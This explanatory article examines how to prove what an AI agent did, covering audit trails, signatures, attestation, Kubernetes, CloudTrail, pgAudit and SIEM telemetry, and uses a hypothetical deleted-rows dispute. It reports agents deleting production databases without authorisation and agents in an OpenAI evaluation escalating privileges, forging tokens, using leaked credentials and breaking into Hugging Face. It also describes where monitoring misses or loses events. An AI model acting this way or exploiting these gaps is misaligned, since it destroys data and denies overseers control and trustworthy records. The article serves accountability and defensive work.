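# Proving what an AI agent did: audit logs, non-repudiation and attestation

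## What should a record of an agent's actions prove?

An audit trail is a time-ordered record of actions that an organisation keeps so that someone can later reconstruct and check them. Companies have long kept audit trails of what employees and programs do on their systems, and AI agents now act on the same systems. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, with tools that let it run shell commands, change databases, install packages or send requests to other companies' services. A tool call is one request by the model for such an action, together with its execution and result. When a tool call causes a loss, the people affected want to know what the agent did, on whose authority, and who is accountable, but often the only log belongs to one of the parties to the dispute.

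*Right to History* (2026), a paper on verifiable agent execution, distinguishes three tasks: knowing what happened, proving it to third parties, and checking that the agent stayed within its authorised bounds. It argues that the builders of existing agent frameworks have written the policy layer, which limits what agents may do, but left out the evidence layer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes auditability a principle for agents, meaning that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions while it runs and afterwards.

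### A dispute over 4,000 deleted rows

In a hypothetical case, a retailer uses an agent run by a software company, the operator. An employee of the retailer, the user, tells the agent to clear inactive accounts. Minutes later, 4,000 rows are missing from the production (live) customer table, including some for customers with open orders. The operator says the user approved the deletion, but the user denies it. The database provider, a third company, says the request carried valid credentials, the data a client presents to show its identity or permissions.

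On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small software company, with a single call to the company's cloud provider, Railway. Giving Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the request was authenticated and that Railway's interface executed it as it would have executed a command from a person or a deployment script. Nobody had told the agent to delete a database. It had found an access token on the user's machine that covered everything in the account. The credentials were valid, but that did not show whether anyone had authorised the deletion.

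### The path of the tool call

The user's words go to the harness, the software around the model. The harness combines them with standing instructions, earlier messages and descriptions of the available tools, and sends everything to the model as its context. The model returns text containing a structured proposal that names a tool and gives its arguments, in this case to delete all accounts whose last login was more than a year ago. The model executes nothing itself. The harness reads the proposal, may show the user an approval prompt, and passes on the call, so the database never receives the user's words.

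In a careful set-up, the call then goes to a gateway, a separate component that tool calls must pass through and that can check and record them. The gateway forwards the call to the tool server, the program that offers the tool, which translates the call into a database command and attaches a credential. The provider checks the credential, runs the command and returns a result, such as the number of rows deleted. The result then goes into the model's context, and the model writes a closing message to the user.

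| Step | Who could write a record | What that party can observe | Motive to alter or omit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request and approval | The user, on their own device | The words typed, the prompt on the screen, the click | A careless approval would put the loss on the user |
| Model | The company that serves the model | The context it received and the call the model proposed, but not whether the call ran | A badly wrong proposal reflects on its product |
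| Harness | The operator | Nearly the whole exchange, including the approval step | A missing or faulty prompt would make the operator liable |
| Gateway | The operator, or an outside firm that runs the gateway | The call, the rule applied to it and the decision | A rule that should have stopped the call let it through |
| Tool server | Whoever runs the tool | The arguments received and the command sent on | A translation error may have widened the deletion |
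| Effect | The database provider | The credential, the command and the rows affected | Weak access checks or poor backups would be its own fault |

The operator is in an awkward position because it sees the most and, in many set-ups, runs the harness, the gateway and the tool server, though a motive to tamper is not evidence of tampering. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), which describes a log designed to survive disputes, points out that the usual tools for tracing agents assume a cooperative operator. With these tools, the same party produces and reads the log, and can change it. They help that party find bugs, but they weren't built for cases where the operator may have reason to alter the record.

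Splitting the work among several companies removes that concentration but may leave no single party with the complete trace, as *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) warns. The paper describes a chain of responsibility that runs from the user through the agent, a skill (an add-on that extends what the agent can do) and a tool to an outside service. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* makes whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents, responsible for keeping trails coherent across organisations. In the deleted-rows case, that would probably be the operator again.

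### Four properties of a record

People who ask for a "reliable log" may mean any of four things. Integrity means that nobody has changed the record since its author wrote it. Authenticity means that a known party made it. Completeness means that it includes every action it should. Truth of content means that its entries match what happened. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007), a standard reference for internet engineers, distinguishes several of these. It defines data integrity only as the data staying the same, and uses a separate term, "correctness integrity", for the accuracy of the information behind the data. Shirey admits that this second term is little known.

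Suppose the operator hands over a log with three entries. At 14:02 the user asks the agent to clear inactive accounts, at 14:05 the user approves the deletion, and at 14:06 the agent deletes 4,000 rows. An expert confirms that the operator's system wrote all three entries, so the log is authentic, and that they haven't changed since, so it has integrity.

The record may still be incomplete. Suppose that at 14:03 the agent ran a script to tidy up date formats, and the script overwrote the last-login date of 3,100 customers with an old default value. The script reached the database without passing through the gateway, so the gateway wrote no entry. The three existing entries make the deletion look like a correct clean-up of dormant accounts, but the missing one would show that most of the deleted accounts belonged to active customers. No integrity check can find the gap, because nobody removed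 anything. Bindschaedler and colleagues call completeness an explicit non-goal of their design, which protects the events that reach the recorder but does not guarantee that all events reach it. Nian and colleagues give an example where the missing event is a failed attempt. An agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent rewrites the message, and a human approves the second version. If the log holds only the final sending, an auditor cannot tell a clean action from a retry that got round the policy.

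The log may also be untrue. Perhaps the user had earlier ticked a box that let the agent read tables without asking, and the harness wrongly applied this setting to the deletion and wrote "approved by user". Nobody forged that entry, but it was false when the harness wrote it at 14:05, and every later safeguard has preserved it unchanged. An intruder can produce the same result on purpose. Bindschaedler and colleagues concede that once an attacker controls the machine running the recorder, the recorder can protect the older entries but cannot guarantee that new ones are true.

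Even the effect of an action can be hard to state correctly. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists the loss of all backups and "significant data loss". Abdelwahab writes that Railway recovered the database with all its data, and that the backups had only looked unavailable in the interface. The two accounts may describe different days, and Railway has an interest in the milder one. A log entry reading "volume deleted: success" would not have shown whether the data and backups were permanently lost.

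Even a true and complete log is of little use to a user who distrusts the operator if it is kept in an ordinary editable file. Such files seem to be the norm, since only two of the approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed offered any protection against undetected changes. Nian and colleagues also show how one gap in a log's design can make it useless for checking a rule. For example, a rule might require the user's approval before a deletion. A check against the log can find that the rule was followed, broken, or undecidable. It is undecidable whenever the log has no field for something the rule depends on, such as the approval, and adding more entries would not help.

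The word "verified" in a log means little by itself. If the operator's harness marks a deletion as "verified", for example, the operator has checked its own work. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a paper on agents that work with reduced supervision, recommends that a record state who verified the action, on what evidence, and how separate the verifier was from the actor.

### The agent's own account

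After an agent destroys something, people tend to ask it why. In July 2025 an agent from the coding platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025), drawing on social media posts by the entrepreneur testing the agent, reported that it admitted when questioned that it had acted without authorisation. The PocketOS agent gave a fuller confession, from which Live Science took its headline.

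These confessions are model output, generated from whatever the harness has left in the context. That includes the question, which may suggest its own answer, and any earlier calls and results that the harness has not trimmed. If the relevant results are still there, the answer may well be accurate, but this is not guaranteed. The model cannot read the gateway's log or the database unless somebody provides a tool for it, and rewording the question may change the answer. The same is true of the message with which an agent closes a task. If the agent in the deleted-rows case reports that it "removed about 400 inactive accounts", that is a claim to compare with the provider's row count.

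Bindschaedler and colleagues build this distinction into their log. Its effects field records the observable outcome, such as a return value or a changed state, but not the agent's interpretation of it. The researchers also exclude the model's written reasoning, partly because it varies between models and versions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*, by contrast, recommends that developers log reasoning, including rejected plans. Logged reasoning may help an investigator work out why an agent made a call, but it cannot establish that the call ran.

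Instructing the agent to keep its own log does not help either. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) proposes signed records of computations and extends the idea to agents. It rejects self-logging as a way to ensure a complete record, because a bug or a compromised operator could let the action happen and skip the entry.

### Hashes, authentication codes and signatures

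Protection against later changes starts with the hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns any input, whether one log entry or a whole database, into 64 characters. The same input always gives the same hash, while changing "4,000" to "400" in an entry gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share a hash. Had the user received the hash of the log at 14:10, she could check months later whether the operator was producing the same file. A hash that the operator stores next to the log gives her nothing. Computing one takes no secret, so whoever edits an entry can also replace its hash. (A hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the one before, makes a quiet edit harder.)

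A message authentication code is computed with a secret key. According to NIST's *Message Authentication Codes MAC*, the code assures the integrity of a message and the authenticity of its source, and the sender and receiver must first agree on the key. If the user's app attached such a code to every approval, the operator could be confident that no stranger had sent it. But the code would not prove to a court that the user sent the approval, because the operator holds the same key and could have computed the code too.

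Public-key signatures remove this ambiguity by using two keys. The signer signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Shirey notes that nobody can forge a correct signature without the private key. If that key never leaves the user's phone, the operator can check her approval and show it to a court, but could not have forged it. In practice, software signs a hash of the message, so a later change to the message also invalidates the signature.

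What a signature proves depends on who holds the private key. If the operator signs its own log, the signature shows that the operator vouches for the log, but the operator can later rewrite the log and sign it again. Keita and Homan therefore require that the party under examination never hold the signing key.

### Non-repudiation and attestation

To repudiate something is to deny having done it. In its classic sense, non-repudiation means that the sender of a message should not be able to deny sending it, nor the receiver to deny receiving it. Shirey treats proof of origin and proof of receipt as separate services because a system can offer either without the other. Each service supplies evidence that a party can store and later present to an outsider who has to resolve a dispute, though neither prevents anyone from lying.

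*Non-repudiation*, from the US standards institute NIST, collects definitions that cover more than messages. One includes protection against a person who falsely denies an action, such as approving information. Here, the operator alleges that the user gave an approval, and the user denies it. Keita and Homan extend the term to agents' actions and define it formally.

In the model of the process that Shirey reproduces, someone requests evidence before the critical action, and the system generates it when the action occurs, with the involvement of the person who might later deny the action. The operator's entry "approved by user" fails that test because the user took no part in making it, so it is only the operator's statement about her. A signature from her own device, covering the exact deletion, would provide a statement from the user herself.

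Shirey also distinguishes technical from legal non-repudiation. Technical non-repudiation assures anyone relying on a signature that a particular private key made it. Legal non-repudiation concerns how well one can establish who possessed or controlled that key. If the user's phone had been left unlocked on a shared desk, the signature would still be technically valid, but people could dispute who had used the phone. An access token like the one in the PocketOS case provides even weaker evidence, since anyone who obtains a copy can send requests that look the same as the owner's.

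In the broad sense, an attestation is a signed statement about how something was made or what state it was in. Keita and Homan use the term this way for a record of a computation (the code, settings and output) signed by an independent service. In the narrower sense, called remote attestation, a distant machine supplies hardware-signed evidence about which software it is running. IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* names three roles: an Attester produces evidence about itself, a Verifier appraises that evidence against a policy, and a Relying Party uses the result to decide whether to trust the Attester. A bank's system might refuse to transact with a machine that is not known to be in a good state. In the deleted-rows case, remote attestation could show the retailer which version of the gateway software was running at 14:06, but not whether the user had approved the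 deletion.

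## What do container and API logs record?

Most companies already keep logs that can show part of what an agent did, although nobody designed them for agents. Suppose the operator in the deleted-rows dispute runs its agent in a container on its own Kubernetes cluster, and the retailer keeps the customer table in a PostgreSQL database in its Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud account. The operator then holds the container log and the retailer holds the cloud log, so each side has some evidence that the other did not write.

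### Requests to the Kubernetes API server

A container is a running program packaged with the files it needs and isolated from other programs on the machine. Many companies run containers with Kubernetes, which puts one or more of them in a unit called a pod and spreads the pods across a group of machines called a cluster. People and programs control the cluster by sending requests to its API server, for example to create a pod or read a stored password. According to Kubernetes' *Auditing*, this server creates audit records of requests from users, applications and the cluster's own control software. Actions that don't go through the API server don't appear in the audit log.

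One request can produce several events. The server can write one on receiving the request (the RequestReceived stage) and another when it has finished responding (ResponseComplete). Long-running requests also have a ResponseStarted stage, when the server has sent the response headers but not yet the body. A fourth stage, Panic, means the server crashed while handling the request.

An administrator controls what the server keeps by writing a policy, which is an ordered list of rules. The server compares each event with the rules from the top, and the first match sets one of four levels:

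- None: the server writes nothing.
- Metadata: it writes who made the request, when, on which resource and with which verb (such as create or delete), but not the content.
- Request: it adds the body of the request, for example the new settings for a pod.
- RequestResponse: it also adds the body of the answer.

The Kubernetes API server records no audit events without a policy file. *kube-apiserver Audit Configuration (v1)* specifies that a request matching no rule in the file gets the level None, which means it isn't logged. An administrator can change this default by ending the list with a catch-all rule. The first matching rule applies, so if an early rule sets a noisy account to None, a later rule that sets full detail has no effect on that account.

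The server can also lose events after it produces them. It either writes them to a file or sends them through a webhook to another service, such as a central monitoring system. By default, the webhook buffers events and sends them in batches so that requests don't have to wait. The buffer holds 10,000 events, and the server drops any that arrive when it is full. Kubernetes' default settings allow an average of ten batches a second with at most 400 events each, or 4,000 events a second. A surge to 6,000 a second would fill an empty buffer in about five seconds. The server counts the events it fails to export but doesn't record which ones they were.

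When the Kubernetes API server writes its audit log to a file, by default it doesn't respond to a request until it has processed the audit event. A stricter mode rejects the whole request if the server fails to log its arrival. This is the closest Kubernetes comes to ensuring a complete log, but it depends on the RequestReceived stage. The sample policy in the documentation omits that stage, so a cluster that copied the policy would gain nothing from strict mode. The file is plain text without hashes or signatures, and anyone with administrator rights on the machine can edit it.

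### A shell inside the container

Suppose one of the operator's engineers opened a shell, a prompt for typing commands, in the agent's container at 14:02. The usual command-line tool, kubectl, sends a request to the pod's "exec" subresource on the API server, the address for running commands inside the pod. If the policy covers this request, the log entry records the engineer's account, the time, the network address, the pod and the command named in the request, in this case "sh". Because the request is long-running, the log can also show when the session began and ended.

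The server relays the session as a stream of keystrokes and screen output and records none of it, even at the RequestResponse level. The entry would look the same whether the engineer listed a few files or rewrote 3,100 login dates. If the engineer sends a complete command, such as "python fix_dates.py", instead of typing at a prompt, the log includes the command and its arguments because they are part of the request. It still omits the text of the script.

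How much the audit log records about an agent therefore depends on where its harness runs. Some harnesses run outside the container and send each shell command as a separate exec request, which can leave one audit entry per command. A harness inside the container starts commands as ordinary processes, so the API server receives no request for them. The audit log might then show only the creation and deletion of the agent's pod.

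An administrator can also easily fail to log the opening of the shell. According to Kubernetes' documentation, a rule for "pods" does not match requests to a pod's subresources, so an administrator who wrote that rule and no catch-all would log every new pod but no shell. Requests can also bypass the API server. Every machine in the cluster runs a kubelet, a program that starts the machine's containers and has its own interface. Someone with the right credentials can ask the kubelet directly to run a command in a container, and the API server's audit log will not record it. In July 2026, agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's incident report of August 2026 lists kubelet access as one of the means one agent used to gain full control of a Hugging Face machine.

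### What monitoring on the host adds

To record what happens inside a container, the operator has to monitor the machine it runs on. Containers on one machine normally share its kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls files, processes and network connections. To start another program, open a file or contact a server, a program makes a system call to the kernel. Kernel-level monitoring does not rely on the harness, the gateway or the API server, so it can detect commands that bypassed all three.

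Linux has a built-in audit system for this purpose. An administrator loads rules, for example to record every program that starts, and the kernel then logs the time, the program, its arguments, the user, and the IDs of the process and its parent. From the parent IDs, an investigator can work out that the harness started a shell, which started Python. Linux audit also records a login identity that stays with a person's processes even after they switch to an administrator account. This field is usually empty for processes in containers, because nobody logged in to the machine to start them. For the engineer's shell, the investigator must therefore match the name in the Kubernetes log to the commands in the host's log by time and process.

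Many newer sensors use eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs at chosen points in the kernel. Falco and Tetragon, two open-source eBPF sensors, can attach container and pod names to each event, which removes much of the work of matching events to containers.

Both methods record a program's interactions with the kernel, but not its purpose. For the script that changed the login dates at 14:03, they could show that Python started with the file "fix_dates.py" and connected to the database. They ordinarily wouldn't show the command the script sent in SQL, the language for querying and changing databases, because the connection is encrypted. They also wouldn't show the script's text, which would be lost unless somebody had kept a copy. Some shell commands, such as "echo", are built into the shell and start no new program, so a rule that records only program starts misses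 them. Programs can also pass file and network operations to the kernel through a shared queue called io_uring, and a sensor that watches only system calls may not record these operations. Like the Kubernetes webhook, these systems use buffers that can overflow.

Full control of the host is a more serious problem, since whoever has it can stop the sensor or edit the local log. On 19 July, agents in OpenAI's research environment gained full control of one of the machines that ran the company's containers. OpenAI has since begun to deploy more host-level sensors, and it also required its research workloads to run in small virtual machines. These improve isolation but make monitoring harder, because each has its own kernel and the host's kernel does not handle the individual system calls inside it. To record those calls, a sensor has to run inside the virtual machine, where the agent can attack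 it more easily.

Agents often work in containers that exist for a single task. When Kubernetes deletes a pod, the contents of its memory are lost, along with any files the agent wrote outside permanent storage. Those files may include scripts it ran, its shell history and its temporary credentials. The program output that the kubelet kept on the machine is soon deleted too. The API server's log entries may survive, and so may the image from which the container started, but the image shows only the starting state. Responders can destroy the same evidence when they terminate a pod or reinstall a machine to stop an intruder. When OpenAI took a compromised server offline on 5 July, it preserved the server's storage.

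### What CloudTrail records by default

On the retailer's side, AWS CloudTrail logs requests to Amazon's cloud services. AWS's *CloudTrail concepts* distinguishes management events, which concern the set-up of resources, from data events, which concern operations on or inside them. Management events include changing permissions or setting up a log, while data events include deleting an item from a table. CloudTrail logs management events by default, but it logs data events only for the resource types the customer selects, and AWS charges extra for them. The log would normally show that an agent deleted a whole database through AWS's interface, but it might not show that an agent deleted 4,000 rows.

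AWS has added data-event types for its own agent services, including an agent gateway, a code interpreter and workload identities. These event types are also off until the customer selects them.

Even with the right event type switched on, the log may not contain the command. Suppose the agent used the RDS Data API, an interface for sending SQL to an Amazon database as web requests. CloudTrail could show which identity called "ExecuteStatement", on which database cluster and when. AWS warns that the event does not show the database name, the schema name or the SQL statement. Reading one row and deleting thousands could therefore look the same in the log. If the agent had connected directly to PostgreSQL, as many programs do, CloudTrail would have no event for the statement.

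The database's own log can record the statement. AWS's *Using pgAudit to log database activity* describes a PostgreSQL extension that can track changes to particular tables and record the user who made them. Its default setting, "none", logs no changes, according to AWS's *Reference for the pgAudit extension*. AWS lists the commands that insert, update or delete rows under the setting "write". If the retailer had chosen "write" beforehand, the log would contain both the update at 14:03 and the deletion at 14:06. The update would be logged even though it bypassed the gateway, because the database had to execute it.

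CloudTrail's entries also arrive late. AWS's *How CloudTrail works* gives an average delay of about five minutes but does not guarantee it, so a retailer who checked at 14:07 might find nothing. The entries come in no particular order, so an investigator has to sort them by timestamp. Every customer can view the past 90 days of management events in a history that AWS describes as immutable and that changes to the customer's settings do not affect. To keep events for longer or to log data events, the customer can set up a trail, which delivers log files to storage that the customer controls. If this storage is unreachable, CloudTrail retries delivery for 30 days.

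### Signed digest files

The retailer controls the storage, so the operator may suspect it of editing the log files. To address this, CloudTrail delivers a digest file every hour. According to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*, the digest lists the log files delivered in that hour and gives a SHA-256 hash for each. It also contains the previous digest's hash and signature. AWS signs every digest with a private key, using a different key for each geographic region.

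To check the logs for a period, the retailer runs a command that starts with the newest digest and works backward. For each digest, the command confirms that the file is still in its original location and that its signature is valid, then recomputes the hash of every log file it lists. If the retailer had changed an entry, the hash of that log file would no longer match. If it had deleted the log file, the digest would still list it, and if it had deleted the digest too, the next digest would still refer to it. CloudTrail issues a digest even for an hour without activity, with an empty list of log files, so a missing digest can't be explained by inactivity.

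The chain covers only the periods when validation was on. AWS's *Enabling log file integrity validation for CloudTrail* states that validation is on by default for new trails created in the web console, but customers who use the command line must turn it on. In one of AWS's examples, a customer switches validation off at noon on 2 January and on again at noon on 10 January. CloudTrail creates no digests for the log files delivered in those eight days, and the new chain does not refer back to the old one. If the customer stops logging, a final digest can cover events up to and including the command that stopped it. An investigator could then find out which credential stopped the logging, but not what happened afterwards.

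A reader who looks only at the last line of a check's results can miss an unverified hour. In a sample from AWS, 22 of 23 digests are valid and one has a bad signature, yet the last line reports that 63 of 63 log files are valid. That total excludes log files listed only in the invalid digest, because the command cannot check them. The command also ignores any file in the storage area that no digest mentions, so the presence of a file there does not show that CloudTrail delivered it. The check can also raise false alarms after a delivery failure, because the digests may arrive out of order and the chain may look broken for a while.

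With valid digests, the operator no longer has to trust the retailer to leave the files alone, but both have to trust AWS. AWS receives the requests, writes the events, computes the hashes and holds the private key. A customer can write its own checking program, but under AWS's *Custom implementations of CloudTrail log file integrity validation*, that program fetches the public keys from AWS. If AWS left out an event or signed a second version of the log, the check would still succeed. Bindschaedler and colleagues, who compare part of their own design to CloudTrail's digests, point out that signed digests work only between parties that have agreed in advance whose key to trust. The retailer and the operator would probably accept AWS's key, because AWS gains little from either side's version of events. They would have less reason to accept it if a fault in the database service might have caused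 the loss.

The operator also depends on what the retailer chose to log before the dispute. A company can limit its staff's control over the logs with an organisation trail, which users of the organisation's individual accounts can view but not change or delete. The company's central account still controls the trail.

### Which agent used the credential?

AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* says that a validated log file lets a customer assert that "particular user credentials" performed an action. The wording is careful, since a credential is neither a person nor an agent. According to AWS, an event's identity information can show whether a request came with a user's credentials, with temporary credentials for a role, or from another AWS service. If an employee of the retailer gave the agent her own access key, its requests and hers would be logged under the same name. The network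 address or client software might help separate them, but not if the agent ran on her laptop and used the same tools.

CloudTrail marks requests that an AWS service makes on a user's behalf. For example, when a customer uses CloudFormation to create resources from a template, a field in the resulting events can identify CloudFormation. CloudTrail adds no such mark when an outside agent uses the customer's key.

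The opposite problem arises when many agents share an account. Before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI ran agents in isolated containers and let them install software through Artifactory, a package server. According to OpenAI, many of these workloads used the same Artifactory credential by design. In May 2026, agents began to leave notes for one another on the server, asking for files they needed for their tasks. The shared credential already allowed them to write files, so they didn't have to break in. A log that identifies clients only by credential would show a note and its reply as coming from the same account.

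The names in the log became less informative as the agents gained more access. On 26 June, the agents exploited a flaw in the server's token renewal, obtained an administrator token and created two new accounts, "karchive7dee-admin" and "minizfe78". OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, but on 9 July the rebuilt server issued one-year access tokens to anonymous clients. Later that month, agents used a stolen signing key to forge administrator tokens that the server accepted. At Hugging Face, agents used tokens that real users had exposed on the internet, so their requests carried the identities of uninvolved people.

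OpenAI's report establishes that the agents shared a credential. The credential alone therefore could not distinguish them, but OpenAI also had records of the evaluation runs, which it could compare with the server's activity by time and content to help distinguish them. An outsider with only the server's log could not have made that comparison.

Giving each agent run its own short-lived credential would make the log more useful. Kubernetes can issue tokens tied to a particular pod, and recent versions can include the pod's name in the audit entry. On AWS, a program that assumes a role can name the session, for example after the run number, but that name is only as reliable as the software that chose it. Even a separate credential does not show whose instructions the agent was acting on. Delegation tokens are designed to record that.

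### The deleted rows again

In the retailer's dispute, these logs could answer several of the factual questions, provided that somebody had switched them on in time.

| Question | Log that could answer it | Setting needed beforehand | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a deletion reach the table at 14:06? | Database log (pgAudit) | "Write" | Whether anyone authorised it |
| Did something change the login dates first? | Database log; host monitoring for the start of the script | "Write"; a rule for program starts | Why the agent ran the script |
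| Did an engineer open a shell in the agent's container? | Kubernetes audit log | A rule that covers exec requests | What the engineer typed |
| Which credential made the request? | Database log, or CloudTrail if the agent used the Data API | "Write", or data events for the database | Whether a person or an agent used it |
| Did the retailer switch off its trail? | CloudTrail management events | None for the first 90 days | What data events the trail missed |
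| Did the user approve the deletion? | None of them | – | The whole question |

The second row could change the outcome of the dispute, because the operator's log has no entry for the change to the login dates. Linking that change to the agent would take more work, because the Kubernetes log identifies a pod, the host's log a process and the database log a database user, and none of them records a tool call ID that would connect the three. The investigator would have to match the entries by time, on machines whose clocks may differ by a few seconds. If several agents were using the same database account at 14:03, the times might not be enough to identify the right one.

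None of these logs record the approval, because the user's click went to the operator's harness and sent no request to the Kubernetes API server or AWS. Host monitoring could show at most that the harness received some network traffic at 14:05, and it would show the same if she had clicked "reject".

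## What does central security monitoring (SIEM) add?

A security information and event management system (SIEM) collects logs from many machines and services, converts them to common fields, lets analysts search them together, and raises alerts when events match a rule. The operator in the deleted-rows dispute could use a SIEM to search its harness's records and its Kubernetes audit log together. The database log belongs to the retailer, which would have to provide a copy.

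### Getting events off the machine

An intruder who takes over the agent's machine can edit the log files there, but not copies already sent elsewhere. Bindschaedler and colleagues assume that at least one of three safeguards survives a break-in, and one of the three is such a copy.

Niemi's *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic* describes such a set-up at Elastic, a company that sells a SIEM. Elastic's employees use Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and a related desktop agent, Cowork. Both agents send telemetry (data about their own operation) to a central collector, which forwards it to the SIEM. The employees' machines need only a token for sending events, while the collector holds the password for the SIEM's database. Someone who takes over a laptop can therefore send false events but does not get the password for changing old ones. However, the example configuration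 gives every machine the same token, and the user's email address is only a field in the event, so anyone with the token could send events under a colleague's name.

Events can also fail to arrive, and an analyst may mistake the silence for an idle agent. Claude Code exports nothing until someone switches telemetry on. Some companies use a script to supply the login details for the export, and Anthropic warns that if the script fails, the SIEM receives nothing from the session until it works again. A settings file in the repository the agent is working in can turn off part of the export, unless an administrator has fixed that setting centrally. Cowork runs in a sandbox, and if the sandbox's network rules block the collector, the export fails without an error message.

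Claude Code numbers the events in each session in sequence, so an analyst who finds events 41, 42 and 44 knows that event 43 is missing. The numbers would not reveal the loss of the last few events or of a whole session.

Companies also discard telemetry on purpose to save storage. In tail sampling, the collector holds a task's records until the task ends, then decides whether to keep them. For example, it might keep every task that failed or ran slowly, and 5% of the rest. If the deletion of the 4,000 rows was quick and successful, this rule would discard its record 19 times out of 20. The collector can also lose records before it decides whether to keep them. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) explains that any change to the collector's configuration restarts all its components, and the sampling component loses its accumulated data each time. The collector's developers have accepted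 a proposal to restart only the affected parts.

### What an agent's trace contains

Claude Code's telemetry uses OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that provides common telemetry formats. A span records one operation, with its start and end times, and a trace is the set of spans for one task. Each span has its own ID and usually its parent's ID, so an analyst can follow a user's request to a model call and then to a tool call.

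OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the fields of a span for executing a tool. For the deletion, the main ones might look like this:

| Field | When software should record it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Always | execute_tool |
| Tool name | Always, since version 1.41 | delete_accounts |
| Tool call ID | If available | call_81 |
| Error type | If the call failed | – |
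| Arguments | Only if someone switches this on | Last login more than a year ago |
| Result | Only if someone switches this on | 4,000 rows deleted |

By default, the span could show that the agent called "delete_accounts" at 14:06 without an error, but not which accounts it deleted or how many. The conventions also omit prompts and model outputs by default, because these are often large and may be sensitive. For production systems with sensitive data or a lot of telemetry, they recommend storing this content separately, with its own access controls, and putting a reference in the span. An investigator would then need both stores, and the reference would be useless if the content had already expired.

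The tool span has no field for a person's approval. Claude Code reports approvals in a separate event, which shows whether a person approved that one call, a person had earlier chosen "always allow", or a setting allowed the call automatically. In the deleted-rows case, an event that listed a setting as the source of the approval would contradict the harness's false entry "approved by user". But the same harness would write both records, so the same fault could make both wrong.

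OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions are not final. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, still labelled them "Development", and had made no official release there by 21 August. Field names have already changed. For example, version 1.37 replaced "gen_ai.system", the field for the model's provider, with "gen_ai.provider.name" (Greptime, 2026).

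### Common fields and different clocks

Parsing converts each source's format into fields that an analyst can search. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the benefit by searching artificial agent logs for the decisions of guardrails, the checks that allow or block an action. A search by field returned only relevant entries, while 1.3% of plain text search results were relevant. When the search was for delegations between agents, 7.7% of the text search results were relevant. The researchers designed the fields themselves, so the gap may be smaller with ordinary logs.

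Parsing errors are easy to miss. An alert rule that still looks for "gen_ai.system" finds nothing in newer events, which looks the same as no activity. In Elastic's set-up, the arguments of a tool call arrive as a block of text, which the SIEM splits into fields. If the split fails, the SIEM ignores the error and stores the event without those fields. A search by field then misses the command, although the original text is still there. Datadog notes that OpenTelemetry's collector now also ignores errors by default in two of its processing components. Ignoring an error is better than discarding the whole event, but only if the company keeps the original text and someone thinks to search it.

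A SIEM can sort events from all its sources by time, but each source uses its own clock. Suppose the harness recorded the approval at 14:05:59 and the database deleted the rows at 14:06:01. If the database's clock was three seconds slow, it would record the deletion at 14:05:58, which would appear to be before the approval. Companies reduce such differences by synchronising their machines with a time server. A SIEM can also store the time at which each event arrived, but this is only a rough check because some services deliver their logs minutes late.

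### Joining the logs of the deleted rows

A shared call identifier lets an investigator connect log entries without relying on timestamps. According to Anthropic, when tracing is on, Claude Code gives each shell command a variable called TRACEPARENT, which contains the IDs of the trace and the tool call's span. Any program that reads the variable can add these IDs to its own records.

Suppose the operator's harness works the same way, runs outside the container and sends each shell command as an exec request. It sets the variable as part of the command, so the Kubernetes audit log records the ID along with the command's arguments. The script's database library then copies the ID into a comment in each SQL statement. PostgreSQL ignores the comment when it runs the statement, but pgAudit logs it with the rest of the text. The tool server adds a comment to the deletion in the same way. With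 the IDs shortened, the combined record would look like this:

| Log | Time in the log | Entry | Span ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness trace | 14:03:10 | Shell command | 7f3a |
| Kubernetes audit log | 14:03:10 | Exec request for "python fix_dates.py" | 7f3a |
| Database log | 14:03:08 | Update of last-login dates | 7f3a |
| Harness trace | 14:06:00 | Call to "delete_accounts" | c21e |
| Database log | 14:05:58 | Deletion from the customer table | c21e |

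A search for 7f3a finds the shell command, the exec request and the update, even though the database's clock was slow. The two harness spans also share a trace ID, so the investigator can see that the date change and the deletion belonged to the same task. This would fill the gap in the operator's three-entry log.

The identifier is a label, not a signature, so a program that can read the variable can copy the ID into an unrelated statement. An agent may also write a script that does not pass the ID on, and the database log would then record the update without the ID.

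Without the identifier, the investigator can still compare times, network addresses, database accounts and the text of the commands. Niemi uses the time and the machine to match Claude Code's events with records of the processes it started. If the retailer's clocks were off by up to three seconds in either direction, the investigator would have to check a six-second window. If 20 agents shared the database account and each sent an update every ten seconds on average, about 12 updates would fall within that window. The investigator could probably identify the right one from its text, since few updates would change last-login dates. But if several agents had run the same script at 14:03, the investigator might be able to show only that one of them had made the change.

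### Alerts and expiry

An alert can help investigators save evidence before it disappears. If a rule had flagged the bulk deletion at 14:06, the operator could have copied the script from the container before Kubernetes deleted the pod.

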